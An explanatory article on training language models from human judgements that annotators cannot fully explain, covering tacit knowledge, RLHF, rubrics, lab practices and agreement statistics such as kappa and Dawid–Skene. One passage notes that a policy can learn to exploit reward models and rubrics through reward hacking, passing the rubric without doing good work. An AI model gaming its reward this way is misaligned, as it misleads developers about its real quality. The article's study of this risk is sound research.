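# Training AI on human judgements that are accurate but hard to explain

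## What is the problem of learning from judges who cannot say why?

Developers train large language models partly on human judgements. People compare pieces of a model's writing and decide which are better, and the developers use those decisions to change how the model writes. Some people who judge well cannot explain how they do it. Suppose a fiction editor spends all year reading pairs of short stories and picking the stronger one. Other editors agree with her picks, and some of the stories go on to win prizes. When a colleague asks for her rule, she says something like "the ending has to feel earned". A newcomer who applies that rule to the next pair of stories will not choose as she does, and a language model given the rule in its prompt may do no better.

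The editor can tell good work from bad. What she lacks is the ability to state her criteria. Criteria are articulable when somebody can put them into words well enough for another person or a model to apply them, and a remark about earned endings falls short of that. (Writing good stories is a further ability, which she may also lack. Judging is often easier than producing, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) exploits that difference to train models on work that no program can check.)

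Developers can train a model using only a record of which story the judge chose each time, so she doesn't need to explain her choices. Yet many current methods start from a written account of what makes an output good. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that developers now improve models mainly through written documents and automatic checks, and that researchers have seldom studied the part of people's preferences that these leave out.

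### Polanyi and the expert systems

Judges who are accurate but cannot explain their judgements have tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do or pick out but cannot fully state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the usual description of it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His standard example was that a person can pick out an acquaintance's face among a million strangers without being able to say which arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth they recognised. Tacit knowledge caused commercial trouble long before it had a name. Henry Bessemer sold the patent for his steelmaking process to buyers who could not get it to work and then sued him. He eventually founded his own steel company, because he could make the process work but could not convey how.

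AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they built expert systems, programs that reasoned from a store of rules to a conclusion such as a diagnosis. The builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, did much of their work by interviewing specialists and turning the answers into rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the field's important technical problems. This step came to take more development time than any other, and researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Some systems worked well, including ones that diagnosed infectious diseases. But *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on the website of the computer scientist Tom Gruber, attributes the failure of expert systems to spread through business computing to this bottleneck. Businesses settled on simple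 databases instead.

It is harder to say how much of the bottleneck came from tacit knowledge. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* lists several causes, including that many tasks had no human experts to interview. Its clearest example of the editor's problem is chess. Every serious chess project had strong players as advisers, but their expertise was "notoriously inarticulable", and no good program relied mainly on rules the players supplied.

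A builder could avoid interviewing the expert for a rule by collecting her decisions and having a program search for a function that reproduced them. The expert then only had to make decisions, which she was good at. By the early 1980s some researchers were building expert systems that learned from cases in this way.

### How a judgement trains a model

One branch of present-day language model training uses the same idea. The model being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for producing outputs. Developers give the policy a prompt, such as a request for a short story about the sale of a family house, and it writes several versions. Each version receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make high-scoring versions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with a new prompt. This is called reinforcement learning,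 and the score is its training signal.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization. For each output in a group that answers the same prompt, the algorithm computes

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose four stories score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages come to roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update pushes the policy towards the first two stories and away from the others. Nothing in the calculation refers to the reason why the first story beat the last, which is why an annotator (a person whose judgements of a model's outputs developers use to train or test it) need not supply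 one.

Human annotators cannot score every output during training, though, because there are too many. When NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each step used 128 prompts with 16 outputs each, or 2,048 outputs to score before the next adjustment. Developers therefore need an automatic substitute for the human judge, and they have three main options.

### Where the score comes from

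The simplest is a program. A checkable reward, usually called a verifiable reward in the literature, is a score that a fixed procedure computes, such as whether the answer to a sum matches the known answer or whether a piece of code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because the program returns the same score every time, runs almost instantly, costs almost nothing, and lets engineers reason about what they are pushing the model towards. That advice does not help much with the editor's stories, where a program can check only simple things such as the word count or whether a paragraph is repeated.

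The next candidate is a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. In training, the scorer is usually an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that takes one criterion at a time, reads it with the prompt and the output, and decides whether the output meets it. The score is a weighted sum of these verdicts. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric* describes a version in which a criterion can have a negative weight and the sum is divided by the total of the positive weights.

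For example, a rubric for fiction might give 3 points if the ending follows from earlier events, 2 if the characters speak in distinct voices, and −1 if the narrator explains the theme. A story whose ending follows from earlier events, but whose characters all sound alike and whose narrator explains the theme, would score 3 − 1 = 2 out of a possible 5, or 0.4. A rubric whose only criterion is "the answer is correct" would be the same as a checkable reward.

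*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes rubrics as appealing because they can be audited. Anyone can read the criteria and see which ones an output met, whereas a bare preference score has to be taken on trust. But applying a written criterion still takes judgement. Whoever applies "The prose is clear", for example, must be able to recognise clear prose. Xie and colleagues had a person check 600 verdicts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that served as their reference judge. The two agreed on 90.9 per cent of them, weighted by importance, and the disagreements clustered in soft criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

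The remaining candidate is a reward model, which developers train on human judgements so that it can score any output. Annotators usually compare two outputs at a time and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to assign scores that predict these choices. Using those scores to train a policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The editor can pick the better output without explaining why, just as she does at work.

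The editor also leaves less for others to inspect. Xie and colleagues point out that a pairwise comparison collapses every criterion into one verdict and does not reveal which aspects of an output were right or wrong. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, similarly criticizes existing reward models for fiction because they produce a score or a preference without explaining why one story is better. The editor's verdicts have the same drawback, which makes it harder for an engineer to find a fault. The missing explanation matters because each of these scores is a proxy that a policy can learn to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is true even of rubrics, which spell out quality in readable parts where a reward model holds it implicitly. The policy still learns to pass the rubric, which may differ from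 doing good work.

A single preference can draw on all three. Spangher and colleagues give the example of predicting which academic papers other researchers will cite. A program might check whether the experiments can be reproduced. A person can explain to an LLM judge that a paper should compare its method with appropriate alternatives. Spangher and colleagues suggest that a model may have to learn to recognise elegant presentation directly from examples of papers that did well and papers that did not.

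People who can list their criteria may still be unable to say how the criteria trade off. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with AI agents that have done damage on a computer and must choose a plan to repair it. The paper has a written list of what a good recovery involves, but an LLM judge working from that list has to rely on its earlier training to weight the items. A reward model fitted to annotators' choices between plans learns the weighting from those choices, including how it changes with the situation, so nobody has to write it down.

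### How laboratories divide the work

In the technical reports of 2025 and 2026, developers use all three sources, each for different tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes one of the clearest divisions. Rule-based programs score logic, code and the following of explicit instructions. For tasks with no checkable answer, a reward model trained on preference pairs compares each output with a fixed reference output and estimates the chance that it would be preferred. For research reports, an LLM judge marks each item in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun's engineers judged the rubric itself by experts' preferences. They found that the middle mark often disagreed with those preferences, so they collapsed the three marks into two.

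*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses programs and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which required extensive human annotation, with rubric-guided training data and had the model being trained act as the judge, so that it learned judging and writing together. The company says that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, similarly combines checkable rewards with a rubric that the model applies to its own outputs. Written standards can also be more general. Anthropic says that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

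Developers still train models on human choices. NVIDIA fitted the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* partly to votes from a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same preference data, but its reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both outputs before scoring them, so the reasons come from the model. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two types of learned reward, because rules cover only what can be expressed deterministically. For style, it uses high-quality responses written by people, which show the model what good writing looks like without anyone having to define it.

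Written standards have therefore become more common. They make sense for a company training one model to do everything from debugging to conversation, because rubrics are easy to reuse and revise. But they may still fail to capture what the fiction editor knows.

### Two assumptions

The case for learning from the editor's choices assumes that nobody can state her criteria, but her own failure to state them is weak evidence for that. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could state if somebody made the effort, bodily skills that scientists might one day describe, and knowledge that is held in the practices of a community and that nobody knows how to spell out. An editor's taste could contain some of each. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita could not get the kneading right in a home bread-making machine it was developing. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of its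 software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After about a year of trials, the engineers had a prototype that reproduced the twist. Tanaka had put into words a part of the baker's skill that the company needed. Somebody who studied the editor's choices closely enough might do the same for her, and a rubric would then be enough. Even where a trained model predicts people's shared preferences better than written criteria do, Spangher and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown the difference to be tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

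The other assumption is that the annotators are accurate, meaning that their judgements usually match the correct answer or a trusted stand-in for it, such as the later verdict of other experts. The editor in the story had a good record, but real annotators often have none. Being unable to explain a choice is not evidence of skill, since people who are guessing cannot explain their choices either. A reward model fitted to confident guesses would train the policy towards those guesses, and nobody could find the mistake by reading the annotators' reasons, because none were recorded.

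## Can people judge accurately without knowing their own criteria?

The usual example of accurate but unexplained judgement is chick sexing. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as early as possible, because males lay no eggs, eat feed and keep the females from food and water. Obvious differences such as the comb take about a month to appear, but a professional chick sexer can tell the sexes apart within hours of hatching. The sexer holds the bird in one hand, spreads its vent open and looks for about half a second at the "bead", a bump the size of a pin head. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) report in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* that professionals sort about 1,000 birds an hour at over 98 per cent accuracy. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right less than about 97 per cent of the time would have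 owed the hatchery money.

Chicken sexers often say that they don't know how they do it. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) quotes one recalling a colleague's remark about a bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." The psychologist Irving Biederman, an outsider, had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over a textbook figure with 18 pictures of chicks' genitals without finding what separated the males from the females.

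### A minute of instruction

Biederman and his colleague Margaret Shiffrar went to see Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They interviewed him while he worked through several hundred birds and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of the 18 pictures. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the male's bead bulged outwards, while the female's was flat or concave. They sketched the contrast for Carlson, who agreed that it distinguished the sexes. Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", so they had put part of the rule into words. But none of the five other professionals the researchers interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram of it in training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having an expert check their answers.

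To find out how much of the skill the rule captured, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick to sort the 18 pictures by sex, and told them that half showed males. One group then studied a sheet for about a minute that explained where to find the bead and which shapes to look for, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. This group's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent to 84 per cent. A comparison group that sorted the pictures twice without the sheet got slightly worse, so a second look does not explain the gain. The five professionals, who averaged 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent.

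The researchers also calculated how often each group got each picture right, and correlated the novices' scores with the professionals'. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.21 before instruction and 0.82 afterwards, so the novices now tended to fail on the same pictures as the professionals. This suggests, more strongly than the accuracy figure does, that the sheet had given the novices something close to what the professionals were using.

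The pictures were much harder than live birds, so the results don't show that the novices had overtaken the experts. The poultry scientist who published the pictures in 1941 had wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting each picture by how common its type is raises the professionals' expected accuracy to 84 per cent and the instructed novices' to 90. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the professionals' shortfall came from working with photographs. With a doubtful live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. One photograph made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong.

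The novices' 84 per cent may also be a little inflated, because the researchers derived their rule from the same 18 pictures they used to test it. They did not try the novices on new pictures or live birds, and they thought it highly unlikely that the novices could have matched professionals on the job, which also takes dextrous handling. The professionals estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and then several years to reach their best, around 99 per cent. They spent most of those years learning rare types, and one sexer counted 45 of these for each sex. The simple contrast may not show in such birds, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers match them to remembered examples instead.

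The sexers' pay depended on a real skill that they could not explain. Yet an outsider could write much of it down on one sheet of paper after asking an expert to point at something instead of describing it. The main things missing from the sheet were how to handle the birds and how to judge the rare ones.

### Reasons that sound right

People tend to answer fluently when researchers ask why they chose something, but their answers may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's filthy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. But 86 per cent of those who had read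 the passage said it had added to the impact, and students who saw it only afterwards predicted that it would have added to the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position pick a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than finding the actual cause by introspection. On this account, people can still report correctly if the true cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. This is a concern for anyone building a rubric from a fiction editor's explanations, because "the ending has to feel earned" might be what editors generally believe about endings and have little to do with how this editor chooses.

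In a famous experiment, fifty-two passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the researchers asked the wrong question. Shoppers may look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. They would then end up with the pair on the right, even though they compared quality throughout. Position would affect their choice only by setting the order of comparison. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, similarly argues that sceptics have confused the decision process,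 which introspection is supposed to reach, with the causes of that process.

This objection clears the shoppers of making things up. It is less help to anyone who wants to use their answers, since "better quality" would still be a false description of four identical pairs. The experiment is also weak evidence about skilled judges, because no choice was right. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

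### Stated weights and fitted weights

Psychologists can compare what people say with what they do more exactly when they control the information. They give a judge many cases, each with values for the same list of cues, meaning the pieces of information that the judge might use. They then find the weights that best reproduce the judge's decisions:

judgement = (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + … + error

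Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain that this splits the variation in someone's judgements into a systematic part, which follows the cues, and an unsystematic remainder. They add that the formula can usefully model a judge without copying the judge's mental steps.

The researchers also ask the judge how much each cue mattered, often by having them divide 100 points among the cues. Suppose an editor's scores for stories fit weights of 0.6 for the ending, 0.3 for the dialogue and 0.1 for originality, but she allots them 40, 30 and 30 points. She correctly ranks the ending first but gives originality three times the weight that fits her scores. Real judges often overstate minor cues and understate major ones in this way. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers in which stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.34.

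Judges do better when they only have to recognise their weights. Reilly and Doherty showed people several profiles of weights and asked them to find their own, in two sets of experiments, the later published as *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). The participants succeeded far more often than the older results would suggest. A later study, which Newell and Shanks also describe, repeated the test with general practitioners who had made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients ten months earlier. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights and chose the three that looked most like their own. The right chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. After ten months, few doctors can have relied on remembering particular numbers.

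Despite this recognition, people's stated weights still missed something that affected their decisions. In almost every case in Reilly and Doherty's experiments, weights fitted to people's earlier decisions predicted their further decisions better than their stated weights did.

Newell and Shanks think that poor questions account for much of this. Researchers usually ask for the weights once, after hundreds of decisions, and the judge may take "important" to mean important in the world rather than in their own choices. Experimenters also often make cues vary independently, which real cues seldom do. A doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs may switch between them from patient to patient and truthfully rate both as very important, but the formula will give each only a moderate weight. Or the judge may be comparing each case with similar past ones instead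 of adding up cues. Better questioning can help. In structured interviews, 19 flight instructors described the rules they used, and for 12 of them those rules predicted their judgements better than fitted weights did.

Other psychologists accept part of this. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) notes that such studies compare two models of the judge, one derived from statistics and one from the judge's own description. A poor match may therefore come from a fault in either model. But Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, and McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) warn against concluding that there are none.

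The best recent evidence favours the view that people know their own criteria. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes listed for each option. The weights people said they gave the attributes correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly without them. Paid observers who saw all of somebody's choices guessed that person's weights less accurately than the person reported them. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

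However, these people had an advantage that the fiction editor lacks. Morris and colleagues gave them the list of attributes and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. They only had to say how much attributes such as size or traffic noise had counted. Biederman had difficulty with the chicks because he didn't know to consider the bead's shape. Nobody has given the editor a list either, and remembering how much each known attribute mattered would not reveal the missing ones.

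Horsey argues that expert judgement works on separate cues, even though many experts feel that they take in the whole at once. He accepts that experts cannot observe the process by introspection, so he is less optimistic than Newell and Shanks about what people know. His main evidence comes from reading. Most people feel that they recognise printed words whole, yet when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, readers often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing. If Horsey is right, an expert's cues can be discovered even when the expert has no idea what they are, though somebody else may have to discover them.

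### When to trust a judgement without reasons

A developer still has to decide whose unexplained judgements to use. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when intuitive judgements can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who used it well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer.

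The situation must therefore contain something worth recognising. Their first condition is a regular environment, in which cues that people can notice now reliably predict what happens later. The second is that the judge has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chick sexing meets both conditions very well. The anatomy is fairly stable, experts check the trainees' birds, and sexers who disagree about a chick can cut it open immediately to check. Picking stocks fails the first condition, since any public information that predicted a share's future value would already be reflected in its price.

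Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Without these conditions, a judge can be confident and still be wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. Skill also varies between tasks. Auditors who are expert with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, so a good record on one task does not show that a judge will be accurate on another.

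It is less clear how the conditions apply to taste. The fiction editor's choices are judged by other people's opinions, so the regularity she needs, if it exists, lies in what readers and other editors go on to value. She does get feedback, but slowly. An annotator who compares chatbot answers all day and never learns which choices held up is in a worse position. Even good conditions show only that a person could have developed skill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe expertise as leading to superior performance that the expert can reproduce, and checking for that requires testing the individual.

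### Why the criteria go unstated

If the editor passes such a test but still cannot say what she looks for, at least three things could be wrong, and they call for different remedies.

Experts who cannot explain their judgements may not have been asked in the right way. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers stopped asking for a general account and asked about particular incidents instead. The nurses then described a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, which may be why general medical knowledge had not suggested them. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme for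 newcomers. Once an interviewer has drawn out criteria like these, they can go into a rubric.

Or an editor may have a name for what she sees but no definition. Experienced birdwatchers can often identify a bird too distant for them to make out its features. They use its overall look, which they call its "jizz", but cannot say what makes it up. Horsey tells of a crowd watching a distant wader with a jizz that nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it proved to be a very common species that had lost its tail, so the tail had evidently been part of the jizz. An "earned" ending may work in the same way. The word is useful because the editor can mark which endings have the quality and which lack it, and somebody can then compare the two groups. On its own in a rubric, it has the same weakness as "The prose is clear".

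Finally, the editor's standard may lie partly in the practices of her community, where Harry Collins locates one kind of knowledge. He gives the example of cycling. A physicist can write down how a rider balances, but riding in traffic depends on understandings between road users that differ from place to place and that people pick up by living there. Similarly, whether a plot twist is stale depends on what other writers have been publishing and what readers have grown tired of. The editor keeps up by reading and by talking to other editors. An interviewer could write down what the editor thinks is stale this year, but the list would go out of date as tastes changed, and the editor would have to keep judging new stories to update it.

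## How can accuracy and consistency be measured when nobody can state the standard?

A developer who pays an editor to keep judging new stories needs to know how often she is right. She may not know what drives her choices, so her reasons are little help, but the developer can still count and compare the choices. The developer measures accuracy by comparing them with answers from another source, and consistency by comparing them with one another or with other annotators' choices. Consistency is easier to measure because it requires no such answers, and people often treat it as a substitute for accuracy.

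### Checking judgements against an answer

Developers often mix gold items, whose correct answers are already established, into an annotator's ordinary work and measure her accuracy as the share she gets right. For example, in *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on whether LLM judges favour their own outputs, a team with more expertise labelled 210 randomly chosen outputs, and the ordinary annotators matched those labels 91 per cent of the time on average. Annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks had to leave the task, and colleagues redid their work.

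A short test like this can catch careless annotators but cannot rank good ones. If an annotator gets 80 of 100 gold items right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. With 400 items and the same 80 per cent score, it still runs from about 76 to 84 per cent.

The answers themselves may also be doubtful. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that gold labels are often just experts' annotations treated as the truth. On that view, the 91 per cent figure is only the rate at which two teams agreed. For *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), Wu, Zeng and colleagues had three experts choose the better item in 250 pairs of designs, book covers or technical documents. The experts' preferred item came first in 95.6 per cent of the pairs, so a program could have matched that score by always choosing the first item,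 or scored 91.2 per cent by reading the filenames. Wu and colleagues could fix the positions by shuffling them, but many of the pairs were also too easy. On all but the purely visual pairs, the experts agreed every time and all five AI models tested got every answer right. Tacit knowledge probably matters most when the choice is close, and a gold set that keeps only the pairs experts agree on will leave out many close choices.

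Later outcomes avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. A chick sexer can check a judgement by opening the chick, and a reviewer who thinks a finding is sound can wait for another laboratory to repeat the experiment. Few outcomes are as quick or as clear as the chick's anatomy, though. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the profits from a business strategy may take a long time to arrive and supply few data points. Outcomes also depend on things other than the quality being judged. A replication can fail because the second laboratory made a mistake, and a story can miss a prize because of who sat on the jury. The editor also sees outcomes mainly for the stories she accepts. If nobody publishes a story she rejected, she won't find out whether she was wrong to reject it.

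When there is neither an outcome to check against nor an agreed answer, developers can ask experts to decide, but the result depends on which experts they ask. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of model outputs. The two experts gave different labels 50.1 per cent of the time. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time.

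Switching from one group to the other did not change the ranking of the six models in the dataset, because most of the reversals cancelled out in the averages. Jha calculates that this was partly luck, and that a ranking of 20 models would almost certainly have changed. A reward model learns from individual pairs rather than averages, so the reversals can still affect what it learns.

### Repeating and circling

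The simplest test of an annotator's consistency is to show her the same pair again once she has had time to forget it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people who had compared chatbot answers three days earlier. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. When the original preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases, or 58.6 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent. The sample is small, but the paper judged slight preferences unreliable enough to exclude them when testing models.

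Changes of mind limit how accurate an annotator can be. If every pair has one right answer, an annotator who judges a pair twice and switches must have been wrong once. Someone who repeats 68 per cent of her choices must therefore be wrong at least 16 per cent of the time on average. Someone who repeats all of them may still be inaccurate, since she may be making the same mistakes each time.

Researchers can also look for inconsistency in data they already have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores the same person gave on pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, a widely used dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because similar prompts are not identical.

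A further sign of inconsistency is a circular preference. Suppose the editor prefers story A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores could produce all three choices, because each story would have to score higher than itself. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so someone who guesses will produce a circle a quarter of the time. If she compares every pair among seven stories, she makes 21 choices, which contain 35 groups of three. A guesser would average almost nine circles, and the most that anyone could produce is 14. Statisticians turn the count into a coefficient:

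consistency = 1 − (circles observed / most circles possible)

An editor with two circles would score 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. She never sees the same pair twice, so she cannot pass by remembering her answers. But a careful editor can also produce a circle. She may have preferred A to B for its ending, B to C for its dialogue and C to A for its originality, and she might make the same choices next month.

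### Agreement between annotators

With two or more annotators, the obvious figure is the percentage of items on which they agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, warns that this can overstate reliability, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

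Chance agreement is the product of the two annotators' rates of using each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two editors mark 100 stories as publishable or not, and agree on 80. If each accepts half the stories, chance agreement is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each accepts 90 stories, chance agreement rises to (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. The negative kappa reflects a real failure, because the editors never agreed on a rejection. Both must have accepted the same 80 stories, and each must have rejected ten that the other accepted.

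Good annotators can also have a low kappa when most items have the same true label. Two people who are each right 95 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, will have a kappa of 0.81 if the true labels split evenly. If 95 per cent of the items truly belong to one label, the same two people will have a kappa of about 0.45. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 400 stated preferences were still valid and said yes to every one. They agreed completely, but chance agreement was also 100 per cent, so kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero). Their agreement also didn't show whether they would have spotted an invalid preference. In pairwise comparisons, developers can avoid much of this problem by shuffling the order, so that the better output is equally likely to come first or second.

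Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and copes with missing judgements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator chooses each label. Alpha can also count small differences as less serious than large ones. If annotators score stories from 1 to 5 and the analyst squares the differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 unit of disagreement and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

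When annotators put a whole set of items in order, analysts can use Kendall's W. They add up the ranks that each item received and measure how far these totals spread around their average:

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of annotators, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total and the average total. Suppose three editors rank four stories, and the stories' ranks add up to 4, 6, 8 and 12. The average total is 7.5, S is 35, and W is 420 / 540, or about 0.78. W would be 1 if the editors' rankings were identical and 0 if every story had the same total.

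James notes that researchers often label ranges of these statistics with words such as "fair" and "substantial", but have never all agreed on the cut-offs. What counts as a good figure depends on the task.

### From agreement to accuracy

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that high agreement among annotators is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Researchers who build datasets nevertheless commonly assume that annotators who agree must be right.

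Take two annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, and whose errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of items. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, and because there is only one wrong answer, they agree on those too. Their total agreement is 68 per cent. With evenly split labels, that gives a kappa of 0.36, and in general

kappa = (2 × accuracy − 1)²

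Fairly accurate annotators can still produce a modest kappa. One could also invert the formula to estimate accuracy from kappa alone, as long as the errors are independent.

Annotators' errors are often not independent. Suppose two annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time but share a dislike of first-person narrators, so that both are wrong on 14 per cent of items instead of the 4 per cent expected from independent errors. They would agree on 88 per cent of items, and a formula that estimates accuracy from agreement by assuming independent errors would put their accuracy at about 94 per cent. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every item and still be wrong on 20 per cent of them.

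*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how often nine LLM judges make errors together on about a thousand items with established answers. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. The paper estimates that the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

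Low agreement between two annotators sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they disagree about a two-way choice that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so a pair who agree only 68 per cent of the time cannot average better than 84 per cent accuracy. High agreement does not establish that annotators are accurate without some evidence about shared errors, because both may give the same wrong answer.

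### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A developer who knew the right answers could easily work out each annotator's error rate, and one who knew the error rates could easily weight the annotators' votes to estimate the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together when neither is known. They were working on medical records, where several doctors might take the same patient's history and nobody knew the true history.

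The method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each item. Suppose annotators are marking stories as strong or weak. The program goes through each annotator's record and works out how often she said "strong" when the provisional answer was strong, and how often she said it when the provisional answer was weak. It also works out what share of stories are strong. Then it goes back to the stories and uses these rates to calculate a new probability that each one is strong:

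weight for "strong" = share of strong stories × chance of each annotator's vote if the story is strong

The program does the same for "weak" and scales the two weights to add up to 1. The new probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the program repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

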